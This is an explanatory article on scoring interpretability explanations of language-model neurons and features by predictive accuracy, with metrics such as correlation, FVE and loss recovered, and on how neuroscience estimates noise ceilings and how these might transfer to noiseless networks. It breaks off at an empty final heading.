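# Predictive accuracy and noise ceilings as standards for judging interpretability explanations

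## What it means to score an explanation by its predictions

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers write explanations of what pieces of the network do, as sentences, diagrams or lists of parts. A wrong explanation can read as well as a right one, so the field needs a way to grade them. One way is to draw predictions from an explanation and grade it by how accurately they match measurements that its writer did not use. Neuroscientists have long judged models of the brain this way. They usually divide the result by a noise ceiling, the best score that even a perfect model could reach on noisy recordings.

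### Activations, neurons, features and circuits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In each of its layers, it computes a list of numbers for every token. An activation is either one of these numbers or the whole list, treated as a vector. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions in a layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. A neuron fires on an input when its activation is positive.

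In 2023 a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Their paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron, which fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A first attempt at describing it might be "the word 'stop' after 'don't'". This is an explanation in the sense used here because it describes a component in a form people can use to make predictions.

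Few neurons are so tidy. Many fire on several unrelated kinds of text, because models represent far more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them. For this reason researchers often explain features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form in two steps:

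h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activation vector. The first line turns it into a longer list h, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The second line approximates x as x̂, a weighted sum of the columns of W_D, each of which is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b to reduce the squared error between x and x̂, with a penalty on the size of h that keeps most of its entries at zero. A feature for "stop" after a negation would then have its own activation at each token, and a researcher could describe and test it just as they would a neuron.

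A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together perform a task. A circuit around the "stop" neuron might contain an attention head, which moves information about an earlier "don't" to the position of the token "stop", the neuron itself, and the later components that use the neuron's output. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have traced real circuits, such as the one in GPT-2 small that identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

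### Turning a sentence into a test

To test the sentence about "stop", a researcher runs the network over some text and records the neuron's activation at every token. A simulator, which is a person or a second language model, receives only the explanation and the text and guesses the activation at each token. The researcher compares the guesses with the recorded activations. Bills and colleagues automated this procedure. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that the team ran 50,000 text samples through GPT-2 XL, gave GPT-4 the 20 on which a neuron fired most strongly, and asked it for an explanation. GPT-4 was also the simulator.

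The test needs held-out data, meaning inputs that nobody used to write or fit the explanation. Otherwise, a list of the 20 phrases would pass as an account of the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, state the same requirement in a framework that covers 19 earlier evaluation methods. The requirement is easy to break by accident. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, have a language model revise an explanation for about five rounds, each time showing it the explanation's score on held-out text. Text that guides the revisions has helped to fit the explanation, so the final score should come from a further set.

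### Correlation and fraction of variance explained

The most common way to compare guesses with the record is Pearson correlation. Write aᵢ for the real activation at token i, pᵢ for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages. Then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² ]

The simulation score is the correlation between simulated and real activations. It is 1 when the simulated activations are an exact increasing linear function of the real ones, 0 when the two have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

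Fraction of variance explained (FVE) is stricter, because it compares the numbers themselves:

FVE = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average activation scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. For whole activation vectors, the squared length of the difference between two vectors replaces each squared difference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to grade text descriptions by how well a second model can rebuild the original vector from them.

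The two scores can differ greatly on the same predictions. Suppose the held-out sentence is "We don't stop for lunch", treated as five tokens, and the neuron's real activation is 4 on "stop" and 1 on "for". The simulator, working on a scale from 0 to 10, predicts 10 on "stop" and 0 elsewhere.

| Token | Real | Predicted | Squared error | Squared distance of real value from its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
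| We | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| don't | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| stop | 4 | 10 | 36 | 9 |
| for | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lunch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 5 | 10 | 37 | 12 |

The correlation is 30/√(12 × 80), or 0.97. The FVE is 1 − 37/12, or −2.08, so a simulator that guessed 1 for every token would have done much better. Nearly all the error comes from the scale of the predictions. Multiplying each prediction by 0.375 and adding 0.25 raises the FVE to 0.94, which is the square of the correlation. In general, r² is the FVE after the best possible linear rescaling of the predictions.

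Which score is fairer depends on what the explanation is for. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" doesn't specify whether the neuron peaks at 4 or at 10, and it seems harsh to mark it down for that. But if someone wants to put the predicted numbers back into the network, a value two and a half times too large is wrong.

### Loss recovered

Putting the numbers back is the idea behind a third score. A language model's loss (its cross-entropy) is the average penalty it pays for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. A researcher replaces part of the model's activations with the values that an explanation or an SAE supplies, lets the model run on, and measures the loss again. Then

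loss recovered = (L_base − L_expl) / (L_base − L_orig)

where L_orig is the loss of the untouched model, L_expl the loss with the replacement, and L_base the loss after a crude replacement that carries no information about the input. A score of 1 means that the model predicts text as well as before.

The score depends heavily on the choice of crude replacement. Karvonen and colleagues set the activations to zero, whereas *SharedSAE* (2026), which builds one dictionary of features for several language models, uses the average activation vector. Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 3.0 and the replacement being scored raises it to 3.4. That replacement scores 0.94 if setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 10.0, but 0.87 if using the average vector raises it only to 6.0.

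Zeroing a central layer damages a model so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) inserted the output of a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to the zero baseline. The resulting loss, however, was what a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute would reach.

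### The choice of test text

All of these scores depend on the test text as well as on the explanation. On "We don't stop for lunch", the broader explanation "the word 'stop'" leads to the same guesses as the correct one, so both score 0.97. The difference appears when the test text also includes "The bus stop was empty", on which the neuron does not activate. Over the ten tokens together, the correct explanation still has a correlation of 0.97, while the broader one falls to 0.62. If the test text rarely mentioned bus stops, the two explanations would get similar scores.

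Gao and colleagues report that this happened with the real neuron, where an explanation covering every "stop" got a high score. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, describes the fault in terms of recall and precision. Recall is the share of the activating text that an explanation picks out, and precision is the share of the picked-out text on which the feature activates. The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall and low precision. An explanation that mentions only "don't" makes the opposite mistake, because it is precise but misses that the neuron also fires after "can't".

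In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) calculated how easily scoring can miss an over-broad explanation. The scores they examined used ten text samples per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001", which is wrong for half of what it covers. If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random samples exposes the error is about one in 2,000, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

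### Activations, interventions and behaviour

A neuron's function includes both what makes it fire and the effects of its firing. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and both explanations predict the same activations.

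To distinguish information that a network uses from information that it only encodes, a researcher has to change an activation and watch the output. Huang and colleagues, who draw this distinction, describe such a test for a neuron that supposedly represents years. The model is given "The year after 2023 is", but the researcher replaces the neuron's activation with the one it had on a different year. If the neuron really represents the year, the model's answer should change to the year after that one. No prediction of this kind follows from the sentence about "stop" until someone adds a claim about how the neuron's firing affects the next word.

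An explanation may also help predict a model's behaviour, meaning its final outputs. Researchers call this simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as the degree to which explanations help a simulator predict those outputs. Anyone who reads English can guess many of a language model's next words without knowing anything about its neurons, so correct predictions alone don't show that an explanation helped. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies the reasons language models give for their own answers, therefore measures how much better a predictor does with the explanation than without it.

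Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, remove the simulator. They work with models that make predictions from tables of data. They take the effect of each input variable from an explanation, add the effects up, and check how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on unseen rows. They fit nothing except a constant, so an empty explanation cannot score well because a clever reader filled in what it lacked. They accept that the score measures what one fixed formula can extract rather than what a person would understand.

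### Three questions about a score

Judging an explanation's score requires knowing the best score an explanation could achieve. A result of 0.6 is mediocre if 1 was achievable but excellent if the limit was 0.65. Neuroscientists estimate this limit from repeated recordings. A network given the same input twice returns essentially the same activations, so measurement noise sets no such limit, but hardly any one-line description will reproduce every activation exactly. *SharedSAE* divides its FVE by that of an SAE dedicated to a single model. This compares it with a good existing method, which a better one could still beat.

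A high score may not establish an explanation's faithfulness, the extent to which it matches what the network actually computes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats faithfulness as the one requirement that an explanation cannot sacrifice to meet others, and warns that good reconstruction does not establish it. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active feature at a time. It could assign every activation vector its own feature and reconstruct each one perfectly, but nobody would learn anything about the model. Researchers also disagree on how to measure faithfulness directly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the fact that existing measures rank explanations differently, and sorts the measures by which inputs they compare,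 how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results.

Finally, it is unclear what score, if any, would justify calling a model safe. OpenAI said that the eventual purpose of explaining neurons was to detect safety problems in its largest models, but it cautioned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the test text. An average over ordinary text can hide rare but important failures. Suppose that in a million tokens the "stop" neuron fires a thousand times as described, and once, just as strongly, on a phrase that triggers some harmful behaviour. An explanation that predicts the thousand cases perfectly but misses the harmful one still has an FVE of 0.999.

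## How neuroscience estimates the best score a model could reach

A neuron in a monkey's visual cortex rarely responds the same way twice to the same picture. Some of the variation comes from the recording equipment and some from other activity in the brain. Sahani and Linden (2002), in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, acknowledge that such variation may reflect meaningful changes in the animal's internal state. But a model that receives only the picture cannot predict the variation, so researchers who build such models count all of it as noise, and the amount of noise determines the noise ceiling.

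### Signal, noise and the ceiling

Suppose researchers show an animal a set of pictures and repeat each one n times. On trial j, the neuron's response to picture x is

R_j(x) = s(x) + e_j(x)

The signal s(x) is the average response that infinitely many repeats would give. The noise e_j(x) has a mean of zero and is independent from trial to trial. S is the variance of the signal across pictures, and N is the variance of the noise on a single trial. Averaging n trials leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by n, so the averaged response Y has a variance of S + N/n.

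A perfect model predicts s(x) exactly. Its covariance with Y is S, because the noise does not covary with the signal. Its correlation with Y is therefore

S / √[S × (S + N/n)] = √[S / (S + N/n)]

The tutorial *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that no model can do better. A prediction that depends only on the picture can covary only with the signal part of Y. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that covariance cannot exceed the standard deviation of the prediction times the standard deviation of the signal. A prediction reaches this limit only if it is an increasing linear function of the signal.

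The quantity under the square root, S/(S + N/n), is the reliability of the averaged response, the share of its variance that would repeat in a fresh set of trials. It is also the highest FVE that a model could reach, because even a perfect model leaves N/n of the total variance, S + N/n, unexplained. The ceiling for correlation is higher because it is the square root of the FVE ceiling.

If a neuron has signal variance S = 1 and single-trial noise variance N = 4, averaging ten trials per picture gives a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.4) = 0.714 and a ceiling on correlation of √0.714 = 0.845. A model that correlates at 0.60 with the averaged responses reaches 0.60/0.845, or 71%, of that ceiling. It explains 0.36 of the total variance, which is 50% of the explainable 0.714. Both percentages are correct, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

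The same model would get a different raw score from a longer or shorter experiment:

| Trials averaged | Reliability | Ceiling on correlation | The model's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.447 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.845 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.909 | 0.953 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.70 |

In every row the model reaches 71% of the ceiling. Its raw correlation more than doubles from the first row to the last, although only the amount of data has changed.

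### Split halves and the missing square root

Researchers have only the noisy responses, so they must estimate S and N or use a method that doesn't require them. The most common method is to randomly split each picture's trials into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across pictures. In the example, each half contains five trials, so its averages have a variance of 1 + 4/5 = 1.8. The halves share only the signal, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/1.8, or 0.556.

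This is the reliability of an average of five trials. The full average of ten has half as much noise variance, and a formula that the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910 makes the adjustment. They were working on mental tests, where a longer test gives a steadier score. If a test has reliability ρ, a test k times as long has reliability

ρ_k = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For two halves, k = 2 and the formula becomes 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. Here it gives 1.111/1.556 = 0.714, the same reliability as before, and the square root is again 0.845. The formula assumes that all trials have the same expected response and independent noise of equal variance. A single random split can give an unusually high or low correlation, so researchers average over many splits. The method works poorly when the correlation between halves is near zero. *Estimating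 noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* describes a typical dataset for this method as hundreds of images with about 50 repeats each.

The last step, the square root, is easy to forget because the split-half reliability is computed from a correlation, even though it is a ceiling on explained variance. In *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) warn against dividing a model's correlation by the reliability itself. In the example, dividing 0.60 by 0.714 instead of 0.845 would raise the model's score from 71% to 84% of the ceiling, and a perfect model would score 118%. The inflation is worse for noisier data, and at a reliability of 0.2 it more than doubles every score. In a systematic literature review, they found that this mistaken reading was the most common one.

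A simulation by Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, suggests how much such errors matter. They generated noisy responses to 362 stimuli with four repeats each, and tested how well ten or so published methods recovered the share of the true signal that a model explained. When the correct answer was 0.5, a split-half method that they attribute to Yamins and colleagues returned 1.04 on average, so a model that captured half of the signal would have looked perfect. Dividing by the reliability instead of its square root would produce an error of about this size. The reliability in the simulation was about 0.5 and the uncorrected r² averaged 0.25, so dividing r by the reliability and then squaring gives 1.0.

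### Signal power and the auditory cortex

Sahani and Linden avoided splitting the data. They worked with power, which here means variance over time, and noted that two easily measured quantities contain the signal and the noise in different proportions. The variance of the averaged response is S + N/n, and the average variance of a single trial is S + N. Solving the two equations for S gives an estimator of the signal power:

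Ŝ = [n × (variance of the average) − (average variance of one trial)] / (n − 1)

In the example this is (10 × 1.4 − 5)/9 = 1. The estimator is unbiased if the noise is independent between trials. The estimate can be negative when a neuron barely responds to the stimulus.

They used it to settle a dispute about neurons in the primary auditory cortex. Some researchers had reported that a linear model described these neurons quite well, while others had found strong nonlinearities. The linear model, called a spectrotemporal receptive field, predicts a neuron's firing as a weighted sum of the sound energy at each frequency over the recent past, in this case the previous 300 milliseconds. Because the earlier studies had handled noise differently, nobody could tell whether a low score came from a bad model or a noisy recording.

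Sahani and Linden played random sequences of chords to six mice and four rats under anaesthetic. They repeated each one-minute sequence 10 or 20 times. They analysed only the 92 of 205 recordings whose signal power was more than one standard error above zero.

Noisy training data also distort a model's fitted parameters, which the ceiling alone does not correct for. A linear model fitted to such data predicts new data worse than the best linear model would, but it scores too well on its training data because it has partly fitted the noise. Sahani and Linden used the training score as an upper estimate of the best linear model's score and the held-out score as a lower one. The gap between the two widens as recordings get noisier, so they plotted both against noise level across all 92 recordings and extrapolated to zero noise.

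At that point the linear model accounted for between 18% and 40% of the signal power on average. As a check, Sahani and Linden ran the same analysis on simulated neurons that were almost linear, and both estimates came out close to 100%. Passing the linear prediction through an adjustable curve, which can, for example, prevent negative predicted firing rates, raised the explained share by only about three percentage points. The linear model therefore failed to predict most of the neurons' reliable response to the chords, and more repeats would not have changed that. The result covers one kind of artificial sound, and they left open whether it would differ for natural sounds.

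Most later studies correct only for noise in the test data. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, therefore call the usual quantity a test-data noise ceiling. It is the score the true model would get with unlimited training data. Experiments using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records signals related to blood flow from small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, often have fewer stimuli than the model has parameters. A model with exactly the right features can then score well below the ceiling because its weights are inaccurate. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues wrote that a more realistic ceiling would account for the training data and the fitting method, but that nobody had yet proposed one.

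### The normalized correlation coefficient

In 2004, Hsu, Borst and Theunissen proposed reporting a model's correlation as a fraction of the ceiling. They called this fraction the normalized correlation coefficient, and it is 71% in the worked example. They estimated the ceiling from split halves, using a formula equivalent to the Spearman-Brown correction followed by a square root.

Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, showed that the splitting is unnecessary. Twenty trials can be divided into halves in 92,378 ways, and each gives a slightly different answer. Sahani and Linden's signal power leads to the same quantity in one step. If P is the model's prediction and Y the averaged response,

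normalized correlation = Cov(Y, P) / √[Var(P) × Ŝ]

They also compared this measure with an older one, signal power explained, which subtracts the variance of the prediction error from the variance of the response and divides by Ŝ. The two measures differ in the same way as correlation and FVE. With its predictions scaled to a variance of 1, the model from the worked example has a normalized correlation of 0.71 and a signal power explained of 0.42. Doubling every prediction would leave the normalized correlation at 0.71 but lower the signal power explained to −1.16, which is worse than the score of 0 for a model that always predicted silence.

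Schoppe and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings from the auditory cortex of ten ferrets listening to natural sounds. Signal power explained was almost equal to the square of the normalized correlation when models predicted a neuron well, but it was often far below zero when they predicted it poorly, even for some neurons where the squared normalized correlation was 20% to 30%. In one experiment with 77 neurons, a few very negative values pulled the average signal power explained down to 15%. Counting those values as zero raised the average to more than 19%. They preferred the normalized correlation because an error of scale is trivial to fix, whereas a low covariance means the model has missed what drives the neuron. The normalized correlation is still used, for example in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, a 2026 study of models of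 the retina.

A normalized score can still be imprecise. Pospisil and Bair's own estimator corrects r² by subtracting the expected contribution of noise from its numerator and denominator. In a simulation with a perfect model, moderate noise and four repeats, the uncorrected r² averaged 0.67 and the corrected r² averaged 1.00. About half of the corrected values were above 1. The true value cannot exceed 1, but some estimates must if they are to average 1. The uncertainty was often much larger in real recordings. For many neurons the confidence interval ran from 0 to 1, so the data were consistent with both a perfect model and a useless one.

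### Ceilings from other people's brains

Many language studies play a long recording once to each of many people, partly because someone who hears a story a second time already knows how it ends. They use the other listeners' responses in place of repeated measurements from the same person. Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, did this with 63 people who listened to stories in an fMRI scanner. They predicted activity in each brain region from the internal vectors of the language model BERT, and expressed each correlation between predicted and measured activity as a percentage of a ceiling. They estimated the ceiling from intersubject correlation, which measures how closely different listeners' responses to the same story rise and fall together.

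A related method, representational similarity analysis, estimates the best possible score as a range instead of a single number. Researchers record how differently a brain region responds to each pair of stimuli, and compare the resulting table with a model's table. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) explains how the range is calculated. The upper end is the average correlation between each person's table and the mean table of the whole group, which is slightly too high because each person is part of the mean. The lower end is calculated the same way, but with each person left out of the mean they are compared with. It is slightly too low because that mean is based on less data.

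Both methods change what the ceiling refers to. Repeated measurements of one brain ideally differ only by noise, but two people's brains also differ in anatomy and in how functions are divided among regions. *Modelling inter-animal variability* (Sagastuy-Brena, Thobani and colleagues, 2022) raises the corresponding problem for animals. Before researchers can use one animal's responses to judge a model of another's, they have to decide which transformations may be used to align the two and find out how much data that takes.

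Brain-Score is a benchmark that ranks artificial networks by how brain-like they are, which Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, introduced for networks that recognize objects. A brain score in the general sense is the accuracy with which a network's activations predict recorded brain responses, usually through a linear model that researchers fit on one part of the recordings and test on another. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, introduced a ceiling for such scores that treats other people's brains as if they were the model. They fitted a linear model to predict one person's responses from those of a pool of n others, and repeated this for pools of different sizes. Larger pools give better predictions, so they extrapolated to an infinite pool by fitting the curve

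ceiling(n) = C × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where C is the estimated ceiling and τ sets how quickly the curve levels off. With τ = 5, for example, a pool of 5 people would reach 63% of C and a pool of 15 would reach 95%.

### When the estimates are too low

If an estimated ceiling is too low, models look better than they are. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues worked out when this happens (*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, November 2026). They derived formulas for four common estimators and treated the extrapolated ceiling separately. Martin Schrimpf, who led the work on Brain-Score, is a joint senior author of the paper.

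Two of the four estimate the ceiling for a model that predicts the average of all trials. These are the split-half method and the across-trial variance method, which measures the noise directly from the spread of responses to the same stimulus. The other two are for models that predict single trials. Leave-one-out correlation compares each trial with the average of the others, and trial-to-mean correlation compares it with the average of all trials, itself included. For the neuron with S = 1, N = 4 and ten trials, and with enough stimuli for chance errors to be negligible, their formulas give:

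| Estimator | Target | Estimate | True ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half, corrected | Average of ten trials | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Across-trial variance | Average of ten trials | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Single trial | 0.372 | 0.447 |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | Single trial | 0.529 | 0.447 |

Leave-one-out correlation underestimates the noise ceiling because the average of the other nine trials is itself noisy. Correlating a trial with the mean of all ten overestimates the ceiling, since that mean includes the trial's own noise. The true ceiling therefore lies between the two estimates, and both errors shrink as trials are added.

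All this holds only if every trial contains the same signal. Maier and colleagues describe each response as a weighted mixture of underlying signals plus noise, and let the weights differ from trial to trial, as they would if each trial came from a different person. For example, a film might evoke two unrelated signals of equal strength, with a voxel following the first in half of the viewers and the second in the other half. The response averaged across viewers is then an equal mixture of the two signals, and each signal correlates with it at only 0.71. As the number of viewers grows, leave-one-out and trial-to-mean correlation both converge to 71% of the true ceiling. A perfect model, fitted to each viewer separately, would score 141% of that estimated ceiling.

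The two methods for averaged responses are less vulnerable because their error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the same example, with ten viewers and a noise variance of 4, they give about 0.70 when the true ceiling is 0.75. With a hundred viewers, the difference nearly disappears.

In principle, the pooled prediction that Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2021 can handle differences between people, because the other viewers' voxels contain both signals and a linear model can pick out the relevant one. But the model has a weight for every voxel of every other viewer, and the film's length limits the data available to fit them, so adding viewers also adds fitting error. The exponential curve leaves out this error and levels off too soon. Both faults make the ceiling too low, and Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why studies frequently report models that exceed it.

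They compared their formulas with simulated recordings and with three real datasets. In the first, one person saw 100 images 12 times each in an fMRI scanner. In the second, one person saw 200 images 80 times each while electrodes on the scalp recorded electrical activity (EEG). In the third, 16 people watched a 48-minute episode of the television series *Sherlock* in a scanner. On the simulated data, the formulas matched the estimates closely except for weak signals with few trials, where the two methods for averaged responses gave values that were too high. In the two image datasets, leave-one-out correlation converged from below and trial-to-mean correlation from above, as expected. In simulations imitating the *Sherlock* data, trial-to-mean correlation dropped below the true ceiling at about eight viewers, and the pooled prediction levelled off far below it.

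The real recordings are a weaker test than the simulated ones because nobody knows their true ceilings. Many combinations of noise and individual differences would produce the same curves. For averaged responses, the true ceiling could be anywhere between the across-trial variance estimate and 1.

Their recommendations follow from this:

- For repeats in one person under constant conditions, use across-trial variance for averaged responses. For single trials, use leave-one-out correlation as a lower bound and trial-to-mean correlation as an upper bound, provided that the trial in question is not much less noisy than the rest.
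- For trials from different people, treat every estimate as a lower bound. For single trials, take the highest of leave-one-out correlation, the pooled prediction and simpler versions of it, and make that choice on separate data.
- Where only a lower bound is available, report the score as an interval, from the raw score to the raw score divided by the bound, with a maximum of 1.

Under the last rule, a raw correlation of 0.30 with a lower bound of 0.40 on the noise ceiling would be reported as between 30% and 75% of the ceiling. A paper would normally report only the 75%, but the data support no more than the range.

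Estimated ceilings can also be too high. If slow drift in the scanner affects several trials in the same way, every method counts it as signal. The right ceiling also depends on what the model is supposed to capture. Maier and colleagues count everything repeatable in a given person's response as signal. Someone interested only in what brains have in common would leave out each person's peculiarities, and the true ceiling would be lower.

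### What neuroscientists use the ceiling for

One use of the noise ceiling is to decide which recordings to analyse. Sahani and Linden dropped more than half of theirs. Pospisil and Bair found that in some state-of-the-art datasets, up to about 40% of recordings failed even a lenient test of signal against noise. Dividing by a small ceiling is risky, since a neuron's score doubles if its true ceiling is 0.20 but is estimated as 0.10. If such neurons are dropped, however, the published average describes only the ones that respond reliably to the chosen stimuli.

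The ceiling can also show where and when brain activity is predictable. *Low-Rank Tensor Encoding Models Decompose Natural Speech Comprehension Processes*, a 2025 study, computed the ceiling from five repeats of one story before fitting any model. Brain activity was most predictable in auditory and language regions. Predictability had a clear peak 100 to 200 milliseconds after the start of a word and, in two of the subjects, a shallower one at around 400 milliseconds.

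Noise ceilings also help compare scores across datasets, laboratories and brain regions, where the recordings differ. Equally good models can have a correlation of 0.32 on single trials and 0.60 on averages of ten, as in the table near the start of this section. For two models tested on the same neuron, dividing by the ceiling doesn't change which one scores higher, because both scores have the same divisor.

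The distance between a model's score and the ceiling helps researchers decide what to do next. If the best model is well below the ceiling, as the linear model of the auditory cortex was, a better model may exist. If the best model has reached a low ceiling, only better recordings can show whether anything is missing. Even a model that reaches a high ceiling may predict the responses without working as the brain does, and researchers need control experiments to check for this. A model at 100% of the ceiling has explained only the part of the response that repeats across trials, which for the neuron in the worked example is a fifth of the variance on any single trial.

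## What could serve as a ceiling in a network without measurement noise

An artificial network has none of the trial-to-trial noise that neuroscientists average out, because its activations are computed from fixed weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes observations of networks as exact and experiments on them as perfectly reproducible. If the noise variance N is 0, the reliability S/(S + N/n) is 1 after a single trial, and so is its square root. Any variance that an explanation fails to predict is then a gap in the explanation, since none of it comes from measurement.

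### Rounding differences

Small differences still remain in practice because computers round the result of every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives exactly 1, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1. A chip that processes a batch of several texts at once may add in a different order when the batch size changes.

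*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured how much the batch size alters activations at the end of a prompt. In BF16, the typical difference was 0.5% to 1.3% of the activation vector's length, depending on the model. In a 32-bit format, two of the three models gave identical activations and the third differed by less than one part in a million. Counting even the largest difference as noise would hardly lower the ceiling. A difference between two runs contains the noise of both, so 1.3% corresponds to a noise variance of 0.013²/2, or about 0.00008 of the squared length. If only a tenth of the squared length varied from input to input, the ceiling on FVE would still be 0.999.

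Most of this variation isn't random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that NVIDIA chips return the same result every time unless the software uses atomic functions, which let parallel processes update one number in whatever order they finish. Modern software for running language models rarely uses these functions. A researcher who keeps the hardware, software and batch the same will therefore get the same activations each time. Major updates to the low-level software shifted the activations by 1% to 5%.

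Rounding matters more when a model writes long answers. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always taking its most probable next token. In BF16, over 90% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems differed somewhere between settings, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. A rounding error can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens, after which the model processes different text. Researchers who study activations can avoid this by running the network on fixed text. The ceiling falls well below 1 only when they try to predict answers the model samples at random.

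*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) runs into the same difficulty with probes, simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. It recommends reporting a floor, the score reached by a declared baseline, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input supports. The probe's result is then the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that it covers. For published probes of language models, the paper's method cannot estimate the ceiling and uses 1 instead. With a floor of 0.2, a score of 0.6 covers half of the distance to 1, but it would cover 80% if the best achievable score were 0.7. Using a ceiling of 1 can therefore make a nearly perfect explanation look mediocre, though it never makes an explanation look better than it is.

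### A perfect score from a copy

A copy of the network, presented as an explanation, easily scores 1 because it predicts every activation on every input. But anyone who didn't understand the original won't understand the copy either. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss a similar case that they call the straightforward explanation, a complete record of the computations the network performs on an input. They grant that it is accurate, precise and testable and gives a full causal account. But it compresses nothing, treats each input separately and contains no general principle.

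The usual safeguards don't rule out a copy of the network. Testing on held-out data rules out a memorised list of examples, but a copy of the weights works just as well on new inputs. A copy is also completely faithful by the definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

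The copy is not brief, so a score means little until the reader knows how long the explanation is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the trade-off between score and length on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much as the one below it, and copy whatever they attend to. They used this explanation to prove that a network is right at least a certain share of the time. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

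| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every possible input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 |
| Split the network into three paths and check far fewer inputs | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Use more of the explanation in place of checking | 2²¹ | 0.702 |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Making it another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. These guarantees understate how well the short explanations predict, because a proof must allow for the worst case in everything it leaves unexplained. The Alignment Research Center's post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes an analysis of the same kind of network that estimates the unexplained errors instead of bounding them. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer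 to the true accuracy.

### Candidates for a lower ceiling

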